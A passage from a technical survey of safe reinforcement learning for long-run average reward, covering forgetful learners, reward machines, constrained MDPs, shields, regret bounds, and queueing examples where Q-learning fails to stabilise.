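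The agent also cannot be sure of reaching the exact optimum, because the rooms may differ by less than its samples can detect. The 2018 paper states that, for every δ between 0 and 1, no policy can guarantee the exact optimum with probability 1 − δ. This claim is slightly too strong, since an agent that picks a room by tossing a coin is right half the time, but the argument does rule out every guaranteed probability above 1/2. Infinite memory doesn't help, because the need to commit to a room limits how much data the agent can collect.

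If the lowest priority in the whole component is even, the agent never has to commit and can keep learning in ever longer phases. With infinite memory, it satisfies the requirement and achieves the exact optimal mean payoff with probability 1.

For MDPs with several maximal end components, the guarantee is that if the run ends up in a component where the requirement can be met, the payoff is probably close to the best within that component. The agent may still end up in a poor component, and Křetínský and colleagues leave open how it should choose a component.

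### Learning by forgetting

An agent that learns once and then relies on its estimates forever has a small probability of making a permanent mistake. The 2018 paper claims that no finite-memory agent can avoid this, even without an additional requirement. *Finite-Memory Near-Optimal Learning for Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run Average Reward* (Kretínský, Michel and colleagues, 2020) refutes the claim with an agent that explores at random for L steps, follows the best policy for its estimates for O steps, then erases everything it has learned and starts again.

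If exploration produces a bad model with probability 1%, an agent that learns only once has a 1% chance of a poor payoff forever. The forgetful agent instead has a bad model in about 1% of its rounds, which lowers its mean payoff by at most 0.01 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With suitable L and O, its mean payoff is within ε of the best with probability 1.

The same trick strengthens the earlier finite-memory result for components in which the agent never has to commit. The agent keeps visiting the required states during its exploration phases, so it meets the requirement and achieves a near-optimal payoff, both with probability 1. Forgetting doesn't help in the corridor example, because the agent can't keep returning to compare the rooms.

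Finite memory still rules out the exact optimum. Suppose action a earns 0.5 per step and b earns an unknown average p. A finite-memory agent can either stop trying b for good, which is a mistake if p = 0.75, or keep trying b at a positive rate forever, which is a mistake if p = 0.25. If it uses b in 1% of its steps and p = 0.25, it loses 2,500 in reward per million steps, so its regret grows linearly. Kretínský and colleagues conclude that PAC guarantees suit finite-memory agents better than regret bounds do. This objection to regret bounds is weak in practice, since a 64-bit counter can count about 18 quintillion steps.

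In simulations with p = 0.75, the agent explored for 1,000 steps and then exploited for 10,000, three times in a row. It earned 0.739 per step, and random exploration accounts for almost all of the shortfall from 0.75. The agent did much worse in a model where it could reach a profitable state only through a transition with probability 0.001. Most of the 150 runs never found this state while exploring, and the average payoff was 0.262, although payoffs close to 1 were possible. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires longer exploration phases.

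The 2020 paper also covers agents that know only some of the transitions. Such an agent can explore boldly, using every action that might keep it within its end component, or cautiously, using only actions certain to do so. In one example, the best policy earns 0.9. A bold agent eventually enters a state it can't leave and earns 0.1, while a cautious agent never discovers the best region and earns about 0.3. Both outcomes are consistent with the theorems, which guarantee that the bold agent does as well as possible where it ends up and the cautious one as well as possible without risk.

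### Turning requirements into rewards

Kazemi and colleagues assume less prior knowledge, giving the agent neither p_min nor the possible transitions. Their method translates the requirement into rewards, and the agent uses an ordinary learning algorithm for average reward.

It applies to absolute liveness specifications, such as returning to the charger infinitely often. At least one run must meet such a specification, and any run that meets it must still do so after any finite prefix is added. Any satisfiable requirement, such as never falling, becomes an absolute liveness specification if it only has to hold from some point on. But the robot may then fall any finite number of times before that point, provided it can recover. In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of meeting an absolute liveness specification is either 0 or 1.

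The translation uses a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the run and determines the rewards. Some of the automaton's transitions are accepting, and a run meets the requirement if the automaton can take accepting transitions infinitely often. The obvious design gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and 0 otherwise. The learner works in the product, a combined model in which each state consists of an environment state and an automaton state.

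Even if the environment is communicating, its product with the automaton for the requirement may not be. Suppose a lamp must eventually stay on forever or eventually stay off forever. The automaton has a separate accepting state for each option, and no run can visit both. Once the agent commits to one option, it can't explore the other, because the run is never restarted.

Kazemi and colleagues add an action that, at a penalty, resets the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. This makes the product communicating again, because the agent can return to its starting state in the environment, reset the automaton and then reach any other state of the product. Finitely many resets do no harm, because what happens before the last reset doesn't affect whether the requirement is met.

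The penalty, if large enough, makes resetting forever worse than eventually stopping. Suppose that every stationary deterministic policy that keeps resetting does so in at least 1% of its steps. Its other rewards average at most 0.99 per step, so a penalty of more than 100 makes its overall average negative. A policy that eventually stops resetting never has a negative average. But in an unknown environment, the operator doesn't know the lowest frequency of resets, so they can't calculate a sufficient penalty. In the experiments, the researchers tuned the penalty by hand, to values between 1 and 150.

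The learning algorithm, differential Q-learning, keeps a value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair and an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After each step from s to s′ with action a, it calculates the error

e = reward − r̄ + max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a).

It then adds αe to Q(s, a) and ηαe to r̄, where α and η are small positive numbers. When the expected error is zero everywhere, the values satisfy the optimality equation for average reward. The convergence proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that α decreases at a suitable rate.

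With a large enough penalty, the learner's policy converges to one that meets the requirement with the highest possible probability. The theorem extends to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also have states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The requirement must then be insensitive to removing prefixes as well as adding them. Two earlier translations use discounted reward with a discount factor close to 1 and also guarantee convergence in the limit. They need restarts because their products may not be communicating.

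To test how much this matters, Kazemi and colleagues ran all three translations without restarts. They tried 200 randomly chosen settings per method and model, with 10 million training steps for each. The earlier translations had no successful setting for many of the models, while the new one had at least one for every model. With restarts allowed for the earlier methods and all settings tuned by hand, the picture was mixed:

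| Model | States | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Earlier translations, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small frozen lake | 16 | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s and 9.88 s |
| Adverse | 202 | 507 | 8.51 s | 7.09 s and 12.56 s |
| Double grid | 1,296 | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s and 3.09 s |
| Busy ring, large | 2,592 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s and 2.33 s |

The new method was fastest on three of the ten models and tied on one. The researchers used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. An operator who doesn't know the model can't run this check, and the convergence theorem gives no other way to tell when to stop.

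### Adding a second objective

The journal version by Kazemi and colleagues, published in March 2026, extends a 2022 conference paper to agents that also maximise an ordinary reward. The objective is lexicographic, meaning the agent maximises the average reward only among policies that meet the requirement with the highest possible probability.

The best policy that meets a hard requirement may need infinite memory. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step it stays at a workbench but must visit a charger infinitely often. If it stays for k steps between visits and each visit takes two steps, it earns k/(k + 2) per step. To come within 0.01 of the optimal average of 1, it has to stay for at least 198 steps at a time. It can reach 1 only by making its stays longer and longer.

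The reward machine for this objective has an extra flag. While the flag is off, the agent receives its ordinary reward, and the flag turns on with a small probability β at each step. While the flag is on, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus a constant that exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. An accepting transition turns the flag off, and the agent can also turn it off directly for a large penalty. If β is small enough and the penalty large enough, every optimal stationary deterministic policy for the product meets the requirement with the highest possible probability and earns within ε of the best average.

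The agent can reach the exact optimum by keeping the learned policy and letting β tend to zero over time. The theorem in the 2025 preprint by Kazemi and colleagues allows any sequence that tends to zero, but some of these decrease too quickly. If β is 1/(i + 1)² in step i, the flag turns on less than once on average over the infinite run, so the robot eventually stops visiting the charger. A slower decrease, such as 1/(i + 1), avoids this because the probabilities add up to infinity.

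In tests on seven models with 2 to 28 states, the learned policies met the requirement with probability 1. The average reward was within 0.005 of the optimum in six models and 0.1 below it in the seventh. The reported average of 0.999 for a two-state model like the workbench example is hard to reconcile with the listed default β of 0.05, which would produce stays of about 20 steps and an average of 0.91. The researchers may have used a smaller β for this model or when evaluating the policy.

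### Limits on average cost

A different kind of requirement limits a long-run average, such as the fraction of time in failure. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises its average reward while keeping the average of a second function g at or above 0. For the queue with a cap of 100 jobs, let g be −0.99 when more than ten jobs are waiting and 0.01 otherwise. The average of g is then at least 0 exactly when more than ten jobs are waiting at most 1% of the time. Constant fast service meets this limit. Under constant slow service, more than ten jobs are waiting about 1.2% of the time, which is over the limit.

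Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, bound both regret and constraint violation over the first T steps of learning. Regret is measured against the best stationary policy that respects the limit, and constraint violation is the sum of −g. With high probability, both are at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier algorithms for weakly communicating MDPs either had bounds that grow faster, such as T^(2/3), or had to solve planning problems with no known efficient method.

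The usual approach puts a price on violations and adjusts it during learning. Each adjustment changes the rewards, which makes it harder to control the learner's value estimates. Yu and colleagues instead add the violation so far, z, to the state. The reward for a step that changes z to z′ becomes

r + Φ(z) − Φ(z′),

where Φ(z) is 0 for z ≤ 0, Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W, and Λ(z − W/2) for z > W. When one adds up these rewards, all the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the total ordinary reward minus Φ at the end. The reward function is now fixed, and z changes in a known way, so the agent has only the original transition probabilities to learn. It plans in √T blocks of √T steps each and adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions.

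The slope of Φ acts as the penalty for each further unit of violation. It is zero until the agent has a positive total violation, then rises to its maximum Λ at z = W = √T. In a run of a million steps, W is 1,000, so the penalty per unit is at most a tenth of Λ for the first 100 units of violation. The agent therefore has little incentive to avoid early violations.

The definition of violation is also lenient, because good behaviour at one time offsets failures at another. Suppose the queue has more than ten jobs at each of the first 10,000 steps of a million-step run, and never again. The violation is 10,000 − 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 0, despite 10,000 consecutive failures. Yu and colleagues mention an older method that tracks a safety budget in the state and gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget runs out. It aims to satisfy the limit with probability 1.

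The operator must also supply quantities that are hard to know in an unknown environment, including the range of the bias of an optimal policy for both r and g, and a margin by which some policy satisfies the limit. The constants are also large. With ten states, two actions, bias ranges of 5, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the bonus for an action stays above 1 until the agent has tried it about 19 billion times. For a run of a million steps, the bound on violations exceeds the worst possible violation. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but these million steps would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or six years at a billion operations per second.

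In simulations of 32,000 steps on a small chain of states, averaged over ten trials, the method's regret and violation grew more slowly than the number of steps. Violation grew linearly for two of the four comparison methods, one of which earned more reward than the best permitted policy by ignoring the limit. The simulations support the claim that the method balances the two objectives, but they can't confirm the constants in the theorem.

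### Shields

A shield prevents a learner from taking actions that a safety model forbids. Křetínský and colleagues describe shielding as first restricting the MDP to states and actions that can't lead to an unsafe state, then running any ordinary learning algorithm on the restricted model. If the safety model includes every possible transition, no run enters an unsafe state, however badly the agent learns. An average-cost constraint doesn't guarantee safety at any individual step.

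However, the agent can't learn anything about the actions the shield forbids. If the safety model includes dangers that don't exist, the shield may permanently exclude the best policy, much as the cautious agent above settles for 0.3 instead of 0.9. The guarantee fails if the model omits a real danger.

A shield also can't directly enforce a return to the charger, because no single action within the permitted region makes a later return impossible. An engineer could replace this requirement with a stricter one that a shield can enforce, such as never staying away for more than 100 steps. But Křetínský and colleagues warn that turning parity objectives into safety requirements can make the payoff arbitrarily worse than their own learner's. Their learner uses the shielding idea to exclude hopeless states, then relies on exploration and the fallback for the rest.

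### Where the proofs need finitely many states

All the learning theorems in this section assume a finite MDP, though for different reasons.

| Method | Finite states required? | Role in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Learning with a fallback, and forgetful learning | Yes | Random exploration reaches every state of a component within a bounded expected time |
| Reward machines | Yes | Among finitely many stationary deterministic policies, those that keep resetting have a lowest positive reset frequency |
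| Average-cost constraints | Yes | The bounds are proportional to the square of the number of states |
| Shields | No | The proof needs only a safe region that the permitted actions never leave |

In the uncapped queue, no fixed number of steps is enough for exploration to reach every length, since reaching length n from an empty queue takes at least n steps. With infinitely many policies, the reset frequencies can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there may be no sufficient penalty.

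By contrast, the earlier rule against weak service when the line exceeds ten jobs is a shield for an infinite model. It bounds the expected average length of the line for any learner, but no shield can keep the line below a fixed length.

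## What can a learning agent guarantee in an infinite state space?

A shield limits the losses during learning, however badly the agent learns. Theorists measure how well it learns by bounding its regret against the best policy. For finite MDPs, their bounds are now close to the best possible. But these bounds grow with the number of states, so for infinite MDPs theorists have to rely on a different assumption, usually that the system is stable.

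### Where the number of states enters

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions, and let all rewards lie between 0 and 1. The span H is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the bias under an optimal policy. It measures how much total reward a bad starting state can cost. Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, present an algorithm whose regret after T steps is of order

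√(HSAT),

up to logarithmic factors and terms that matter less as T grows. This matches a known lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better on all MDPs.

A rough calculation explains the factors. After n trials of an action in some state, the agent knows the expected bias of the next state to within about H/√n, and it can lose about that much reward by relying on this estimate. Over the first N trials, these losses add up to about 2H√N. If the agent spreads its T steps evenly over all SA state-action pairs, the total is about 2H√(SAT). A finer analysis uses the variance of the next state's bias instead of its range, which reduces H to √H. In a deterministic MDP this variance is zero, and the algorithm's regret hardly grows with T.

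Both S and H are infinite for the queue without a cap, but a cap of 100 jobs makes them finite. With the reward (100 − x)/100, H is about 247. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps allows an average of 27 extra jobs in the line. With a cap of 1,000 jobs, it allows about 2,700 extra jobs, which is more than the line can hold. Yet the two queues are practically identical under fast service, because the line almost never reaches 100 jobs.

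Better proofs can't remove this dependence in general. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound with an explicit constant. It uses the diameter D, the expected number of steps that the fastest policy needs between the two states that are hardest to connect. For every learner there is a communicating MDP with diameter at most D in which its expected regret is at least

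0.02 · √(DSAT),

provided that S ≥ 40, A ≥ 10, T ≥ 25DSA and D is large enough relative to log S. At T = 25DSA, this equals 0.004T. So for any run longer than 640,000 steps, some finite MDP makes the learner lose at least 0.4% of the highest possible total reward. No regret bound that grows more slowly than T can cover all finite MDPs at once, let alone all infinite ones.

Even for finite models, the rate √(HSAT) may apply only after a very long time, which Zamir and colleagues call the burn-in cost. The last column below gives the formula's value for the queue capped at 100 jobs, again without constants and logarithms.

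| Algorithm | Must the user know H? | Burn-in cost | Steps for the capped queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMEVI-DT (2024) | No | H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ | 4 × 10¹¹³ |
| Zamir and colleagues | No | H²S³A | 190 billion |
| Zamir and colleagues | Yes | HS³A | 760 million |

The difference between the last two rows is partly unavoidable. Zamir and colleagues prove that any algorithm that isn't given H must have an extra regret term of at least H²SA, whereas the extra term for their algorithm is of order HS²A when it is given H.

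They also bound γ-regret, which compares each reward with the best discounted value from the agent's current state, multiplied by 1 − γ. This comparison makes sense even if some failures are permanent, but a low γ-regret is a poor sign of safety. After a robot falls down the stairs, its rewards are compared with what the best policy could achieve from the foot of the stairs, so the fall itself adds little to the regret.

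### The cost of a long mistake

In a finite MDP with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that takes n bad steps loses at most n + H in total reward, because it loses at most 1 per step and at most H from ending up in a bad state. In the queue, the loss grows with the square of the number of bad steps.

If the earlier learner that begins with weak service switches to fast service after 10,000 steps, its backlog first grows to about 1,000 jobs. The backlog averages about 500 jobs during that growth, for a total of about 5 million job-steps. Clearing it takes about 5,000 steps at the same average and adds 2.5 million. The total is about 7.5 million, compared with 15,000 under constant fast service, although the mean payoff is −1 in both cases.

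Using weak service for n steps in a row adds about 0.075n² to the regret. To keep the regret below 10,000 over 100 million steps, the agent cannot use weak service for much more than 365 steps in a row.

Short mistakes are much less harmful. An agent that picks one of the three services at random in every step completes 0.267 jobs per step on average, which is more than the 0.2 that arrive, and its line has a mean length of 3. The danger is that an agent persists with weak service, which standard exploration methods can encourage. The algorithm of Zamir and colleagues is optimistic, meaning it adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried. These bonuses shrink over time in a finite model, but the uncapped queue always has a longer line that the agent has never seen, and an optimistic agent may let the line grow to explore it.

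### A learner that never recovers

Differential Q-learning, described earlier, is a variant of Q-learning, one of the most widely used learning algorithms. Ordinary Q-learning also keeps a table, in this case of estimated future costs, and at each step updates only the entry for the state and action just used. In a finite MDP, the table converges to the correct values under standard conditions. Ayesta, Foss and colleagues (2025), in *On the instability of local learning algorithms*, prove that in an infinite MDP the agent can instead drift away forever, even though a simple stable policy exists.

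In one of their examples, a dispatcher assigns jobs to two queues. Jobs arrive at a rate of 1.5 per unit of time. The "red" action sends a job to queue 1 with probability 0.45, and the "green" action does so with probability 0.8. While both queues are busy, jobs leave queue 1 at rate 0.1 and queue 2 at rate 0.35. When one queue is empty, jobs leave the other at rate 10.8. While both are busy, the queues therefore change at these average rates:

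| Action | Queue 1 | Queue 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | +0.575 | +0.475 |
| Green | +1.1 | −0.05 |

Constant green is stable because queue 2 slowly empties, and the high service rate then clears queue 1. But if the agent chooses red more than about 9.5% of the time, queue 2 grows as well. Both queues then stay busy, and the high rate never returns.

The agent uses ε-greedy exploration, picking the action that currently looks best with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. All estimates start at zero, so in a new state the two actions are tied and the agent picks red with probability 1/2. Under either action, queue 1 grows by at least 0.29 jobs per event on average, where an event is an arrival or a departure, so the agent eventually leaves every state for good. Whenever queue 1 reaches a record length, the agent is in a state it has never seen, so at least 29% of its choices are in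 new states. It therefore chooses red at least 14.7% of the time, which is above the limit of 9.5%.

The theorem covers a family of two-queue models and every algorithm that stores and updates information only locally, as Q-learning does here. If the probability of red on a first visit lies in a certain range, the process is transient. The paper defines this to mean that for every bounded set of queue lengths, there is a starting state from which the system has a positive probability of never entering the set. The proof shows the stronger property that, after some random time, the queues stay forever in a region where both keep growing.

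The cost in the theorem is the change in the total number of jobs, discounted by γ. As γ approaches 1, this cost grows like 1/(1 − γ) for the learner but stays bounded for constant green. The theorem is not stated for mean payoff, but if the cost is instead the number of waiting jobs, an agent whose queues keep growing has an infinite average cost.

Ayesta and colleagues also simulated 1,000 runs of 10,000 steps each. They tried constant and decreasing learning rates, and used either the number of jobs or the change in that number as the cost. The queues grew in all four combinations, and the curves were indistinguishable. These simulations used a discount factor of 0.1, which makes the agent extremely short-sighted, so they provide little evidence about agents that plan further ahead. The exploration rule, as printed, picks the action with the highest estimated cost, presumably a mistake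 for the lowest. Neither point affects the theorem, which depends only on the first choice in each new state.

In a second example, both constant policies are stable but an even mixture of the two is not. A single server works for two queues, each with arrival rate 1. It completes jobs at rate 1.2 while both queues are busy and at rate 10 when one is empty. If it always serves queue 1 first, that queue empties from time to time and the server speeds up. The same happens if it always serves queue 2 first. But if it divides its time evenly while both are busy, each queue gains 1 job and loses 0.6 per unit of time on average, so both grow. An operator therefore can't make a learner safe just by restricting it to policies that are each stable.

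The proof does not rule out a remedy. Initial estimates that favour green would make the agent choose red less often in new states, but whoever sets these estimates must already know which action is stable. Ayesta and colleagues call favourable initial conditions essential in infinite state spaces, and leave a systematic way of finding them to future work.

### Thompson sampling

*Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes* assumes that the model is known except for a parameter θ, such as the service rates, and that the operator has a prior probability distribution for θ. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a value of θ from its current distribution and follows the optimal policy for that value, a method called Thompson sampling. The episode's learning phase ends when it becomes longer than the previous learning phase or when the agent has doubled the number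 of times it has tried some action in some state. The agent then keeps the same policy, without updating its beliefs, until all queues are empty and it draws a new θ.

With d queues, A actions and at most m arrivals per step, the expected regret is at most of order

d · m^d · √(AT),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states no longer appears. The proof instead bounds the longest queue the agent encounters up to time T, whose expected length grows only like log T. If no queue has ever exceeded M jobs, the agent has seen at most (M + 1)^d states.

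The proof makes the strong assumption that the optimal policy for each possible θ is stable under every possible θ, with uniform constants. Suppose the agent has two services that complete a job with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3 but doesn't know which is which. Both are stable, so the assumption can hold. If the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1 instead, the optimal policy for one value of θ is unstable under the other, and the theorem does not apply.

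In that case, waiting for an empty line is dangerous because an agent that draws the wrong value uses weak service until the line is empty. Starting from a single job, the line empties with probability only 1/2, and otherwise the agent never changes its policy again. When all policies are stable, waiting doesn't cause this problem, and it also prevents the rapid switching that caused the failure in the second example by Ayesta and colleagues.

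The operator must also supply the optimal policy for each θ. For two parallel queues with different servers, nobody knows this policy in general. The paper therefore compares the learner with the best policy from a simpler class of policies that send each job to the queue with the smallest weighted length.

The regret bound includes the learning phase, but it is an average over the prior. If the true θ had a prior probability of 1%, the regret under that θ could be about 100 times the bound.

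### Natural policy gradient

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL*, analyse the natural policy gradient (NPG) for average cost. For each policy, the algorithm estimates Q(x, a), the relative future cost of taking action a once in state x and then following the policy. It then multiplies the probability of each action by

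exp(−η(x) · Q(x, a))

and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Costly actions become less likely.

The step size η(x) depends on the state because mistakes do more harm when the queue is long. Under constant fast service, one step of weak service with x jobs waiting adds 1.5x job-steps, which is 1.5 with one job and 1,500 with a thousand. Earlier analyses used the same step size in every state, which had to be small enough for the worst state and therefore shrank to zero as the state space grew. Murthy and colleagues instead make η(x) smaller in states with long queues.

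Let J_k be the long-run average cost of the k-th policy and J⋆ the lowest possible. After T policies,

Σ (J_k − J⋆) ≤ c′√T + c″T

in expectation. The second term comes from errors in estimating Q and does not shrink with more updates. Suppose the estimates for the queue are off by up to 0.1x² at length x. Under the optimal policy, the average of x² is 3, so c″ is 2 · 0.1 · 3 = 0.6, and the bound allows the average policy to have 0.6 more jobs in the line than necessary.

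This bound leaves out the costs incurred during learning, while sampling and switching between policies, even though it looks like a regret bound. T counts policies rather than steps, and J_k is the cost the k-th policy would have if it ran forever. Murthy and colleagues also say that the theory of estimating Q from samples is not well developed for countable state spaces.

However, they do bound the learning phase by assuming that a drift inequality, of the kind used earlier to verify infinite models, holds with the same constants for every policy. Some systems satisfy this automatically. For example, if each waiting job gives up with probability 0.01 per step, the line stops growing at around 10 jobs even under constant weak service. For other systems, they use a fallback policy known to be stable, which in networks is often MaxWeight, a policy that gives priority to long queues. When the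 total queue length is x, the learner's policy chooses the action with probability min(1, 1/(λx)), and the fallback chooses it otherwise.

For the queue, let the fallback be fast service and λ = 0.1. The learner has full control up to 10 jobs, half the control at 20 and a tenth at 100. The worst it can do is to use weak service whenever it has control. Take V(x) = 2.5x(x + 1) as the drift function:

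| Jobs waiting | Service probability in the worst case | Expected change in V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 | 0.5x + 1 |
| More than 10 | 0.4 − 3/x | 16 − x |

The change is at most 16 − x in every state. The drift bound then implies that the expected average length of the line, from an empty start, is at most 16 over any number of steps, whatever the agent learns. This is weaker than the bound of 12 under the earlier rule that forbids weak service in long lines, but here the learner keeps some control at every length.

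### Stability before optimality

An alternative is to learn a stable policy first. *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space* (Shah, Xie and Xu, 2020) is an early example, although later papers describe its result differently. According to *Bayesian Learning of Optimal Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Shah, Xie and Xu's method finds a stable policy during operation without trying to make it optimal, and assumes discounted, bounded rewards and a drift function for the optimal policy. According to Ayesta and colleagues, the method finds a stable optimal policy but needs a simulator that can sample transitions from any state.

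*Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (2023) builds stability into the cost. The designer chooses a function ℓ of the state, such as the queue length or its square, and the agent minimises the long-run average of

c + ℓ(next state) − ℓ(current state).

Over n steps, the extra terms add up to the final value of ℓ minus its initial value. Under a stable policy, this difference divided by n tends to zero, so the average cost stays the same. The growth of ℓ raises the cost of unstable policies.

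Whether the agent prefers a stable policy can depend on the choice of ℓ. In the earlier version of the queue where only service costs money, weak service is free and every stable policy costs at least 0.5 per step. With ℓ(x) = x, constant weak service costs only 0.1 per step, so the agent still prefers it. With ℓ(x) = x², constant weak service has infinite average cost, so the agent prefers a stable policy. The function ℓ doesn't have to be a true drift function, and experiments in the paper suggest that an approximate one still helps. But the new objective is a long-run average, so it doesn't limit how long the line can get during learning.

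Chadaga and Modiano (2025), in *Drift Plus Optimistic Penalty*, combine the two goals in a network where the agent must learn the costs of the connections. Their method builds on drift-plus-penalty control, which weighs the expected growth of the queues against the cost of each decision. Its regret is of order √T · log T compared with the best policy that knows the arrivals and costs. This result covers the learning phase, but unknown costs are less dangerous than unknown service probabilities, because a wrong cost estimate doesn't by itself change how fast the queues empty.

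For continuous systems, *Near-continuous time Reinforcement Learning for continuous state-action spaces* (2023) assumes a drift condition that holds for every control and every possible parameter value. It then proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the state's distance from the origin stays below a limit of order √log(n/δ) at all times, where n is the number of events so far. For δ = 0.01, this limit rises by about half between the thousandth and the billionth event. The guarantee covers the learning phase and bounds the state itself rather than an average. As in the previous examples, it relies on an assumption that rules out destabilising actions from the start.

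### Linear function approximation

If similar states behave alike, an agent doesn't have to learn about each one separately. In a linear MDP, the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features of the state and action. *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs* (Hong, Chae and colleagues, 2024) proves a regret bound of order H√(d³T) that holds even with infinitely many states.

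The approach replaces the average reward with a discounted reward. In the simpler version for finite MDPs, the discount factor γ is 1 − 1/√T for a run of T steps, or 0.999 for a million steps. The best discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, differs from the best average reward by at most H/√T, or H√T over the whole run. But the span of the value estimates can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) = √T, which would make the bound grow in proportion to T. The algorithm therefore lowers any estimate that exceeds the smallest one by more than 2H.

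The user must supply the features and an upper bound on H. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the optimality equation must have a solution with a finite span. A finite span is plausible for a robot that can return from anywhere in a closed room within a limited time. The condition fails for the queue, even with a 0/1 reward for failure. If failure means more than ten jobs, a line of x jobs stays in failure for at least 5(x − 10) steps on average, so the loss from a bad starting state has no upper limit.

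The algorithm is also limited by its running time, which grows with the number of states even though the regret bound doesn't. It therefore can't run as described on an infinite model. An earlier algorithm with a similar regret bound avoids this dependence, but the running time of a brute-force version grows like a power of T^d, where T is the number of steps and d is the number of features. For a million steps and ten features, T^d is 10⁶⁰.

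The infinite-state methods compare as follows:

| Method | Who ensures stability? | What does the result cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | The operator, by allowing only models and policies that are stable in every combination | Learning phase, on average over the prior |
| Natural policy gradient | The operator, through a drift function valid for all policies or a stable fallback | Long-run costs of the policies; the drift condition also bounds the learning phase |
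| Lyapunov cost shaping (the added ℓ terms) | The agent, guided by a function that the designer chooses | Long-run average |
| Drift-plus-penalty | The control rule, which takes queue growth into account | Learning phase |
| Near-continuous-time learning | The drift assumption on all controls and parameters | Learning phase, with high probability |
| Linear function approximation | The assumption of a finite, known span | Learning phase, for bounded rewards |

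### Regret bounds and computed intervals

A verified interval applies to one policy in one system. Earlier, 46,000 samples of each event were enough to place the mean line length under slow service between 1.58 and 2.63. A regret bound gives a number only if the user knows every quantity in its formula.

UCRL2, a well-known algorithm from 2008, is a favourable case because its constant is explicit. As Shihab and colleagues report, its regret is at most

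34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ. In an unknown system the user doesn't know D, but suppose they do. For the queue with a cap of 100 jobs, D is about 990. With δ = 0.1, the bound falls below T, the worst possible regret, only after about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ steps. At a thousand steps per second, this takes about 41,000 years.

The constants for infinite models can be even larger. The constant c′ of Murthy and colleagues contains the factor 1/p_B², where p_B is a lower bound on the probability of getting from any ordinary state to any other within a fixed number of steps, under every policy. With the drift function that gave the bound of 16 jobs, the ordinary states are the lengths from 0 to 32. Under constant fast service, a line that starts empty holds 32 jobs at any given time with probability below 2⁻³². This makes c′ larger than 10²¹. The same factor appears in the denominator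 of the step size, so an agent that used the theorem's step size would hardly change its policy.

To turn a regret bound into a limit on total cost, the operator also needs a bound on the cost of the best policy, for example from a drift inequality. For an operator without one, a direct bound on queue length is much more useful than a regret bound, although *Finite-Time Minimax Bounds and an Optimal Lyapunov Policy in Queueing Control* describes its departure from regret as mainly methodological.

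Shihab and colleagues propose certificates meant to make regret bounds easier to compare and check. Each certificate gives the constant and the terms it multiplies, the number of steps after which it applies, the information the user must supply, and whether the bound holds in expectation or with high probability. An upper bound also comes with a ledger showing how much each part of the proof contributes to the constant.

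So far, only the contribution from estimating rewards has a proof, with a constant of about 2.4. The contributions from estimating transitions, from random fluctuations and changes between episodes, and from planning errors remain unproved. Shihab and colleagues therefore claim no constant for their upper bound, which would also require the user to supply a limit on H.

The completed certificates are lower bounds, such as the one with the constant 0.02. For S = 40, A = 10, D = 64 and T = 640,000, this bound shows that every learner has an expected regret of at least 2,560 in some MDP of this kind. The UCRL2 upper bound for the same numbers is about 870 million, over a thousand times the worst possible regret of 640,000. The smallest regret that a learner can guarantee could therefore be almost anywhere between 2,560 and 640,000. In tests on the MDPs used in the proof, the certified values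 were only 0.32% to 2.2% of a learner's actual regret.

A lower bound can show an operator that learning will take a lot of resources, but it can't certify that a particular learner is safe. Even a completed upper certificate would differ from a verified interval, because it would hold for a whole class of MDPs and depend on the operator's claim that the system belongs to it.

The certificates also don't cover infinite models, because they assume finitely many states and a finite diameter, and both the lower bound and the planned upper bound contain the number of states, S. For the queue, the bound of 16 jobs is closer to an auditable certificate, because an operator can check it with only an upper limit of 0.2 on the arrival probability and lower limits of 0.4 on fast service and 0.1 on the other services. This bound holds throughout learning, but it doesn't show that the agent ever learns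 to do better than 16 jobs.
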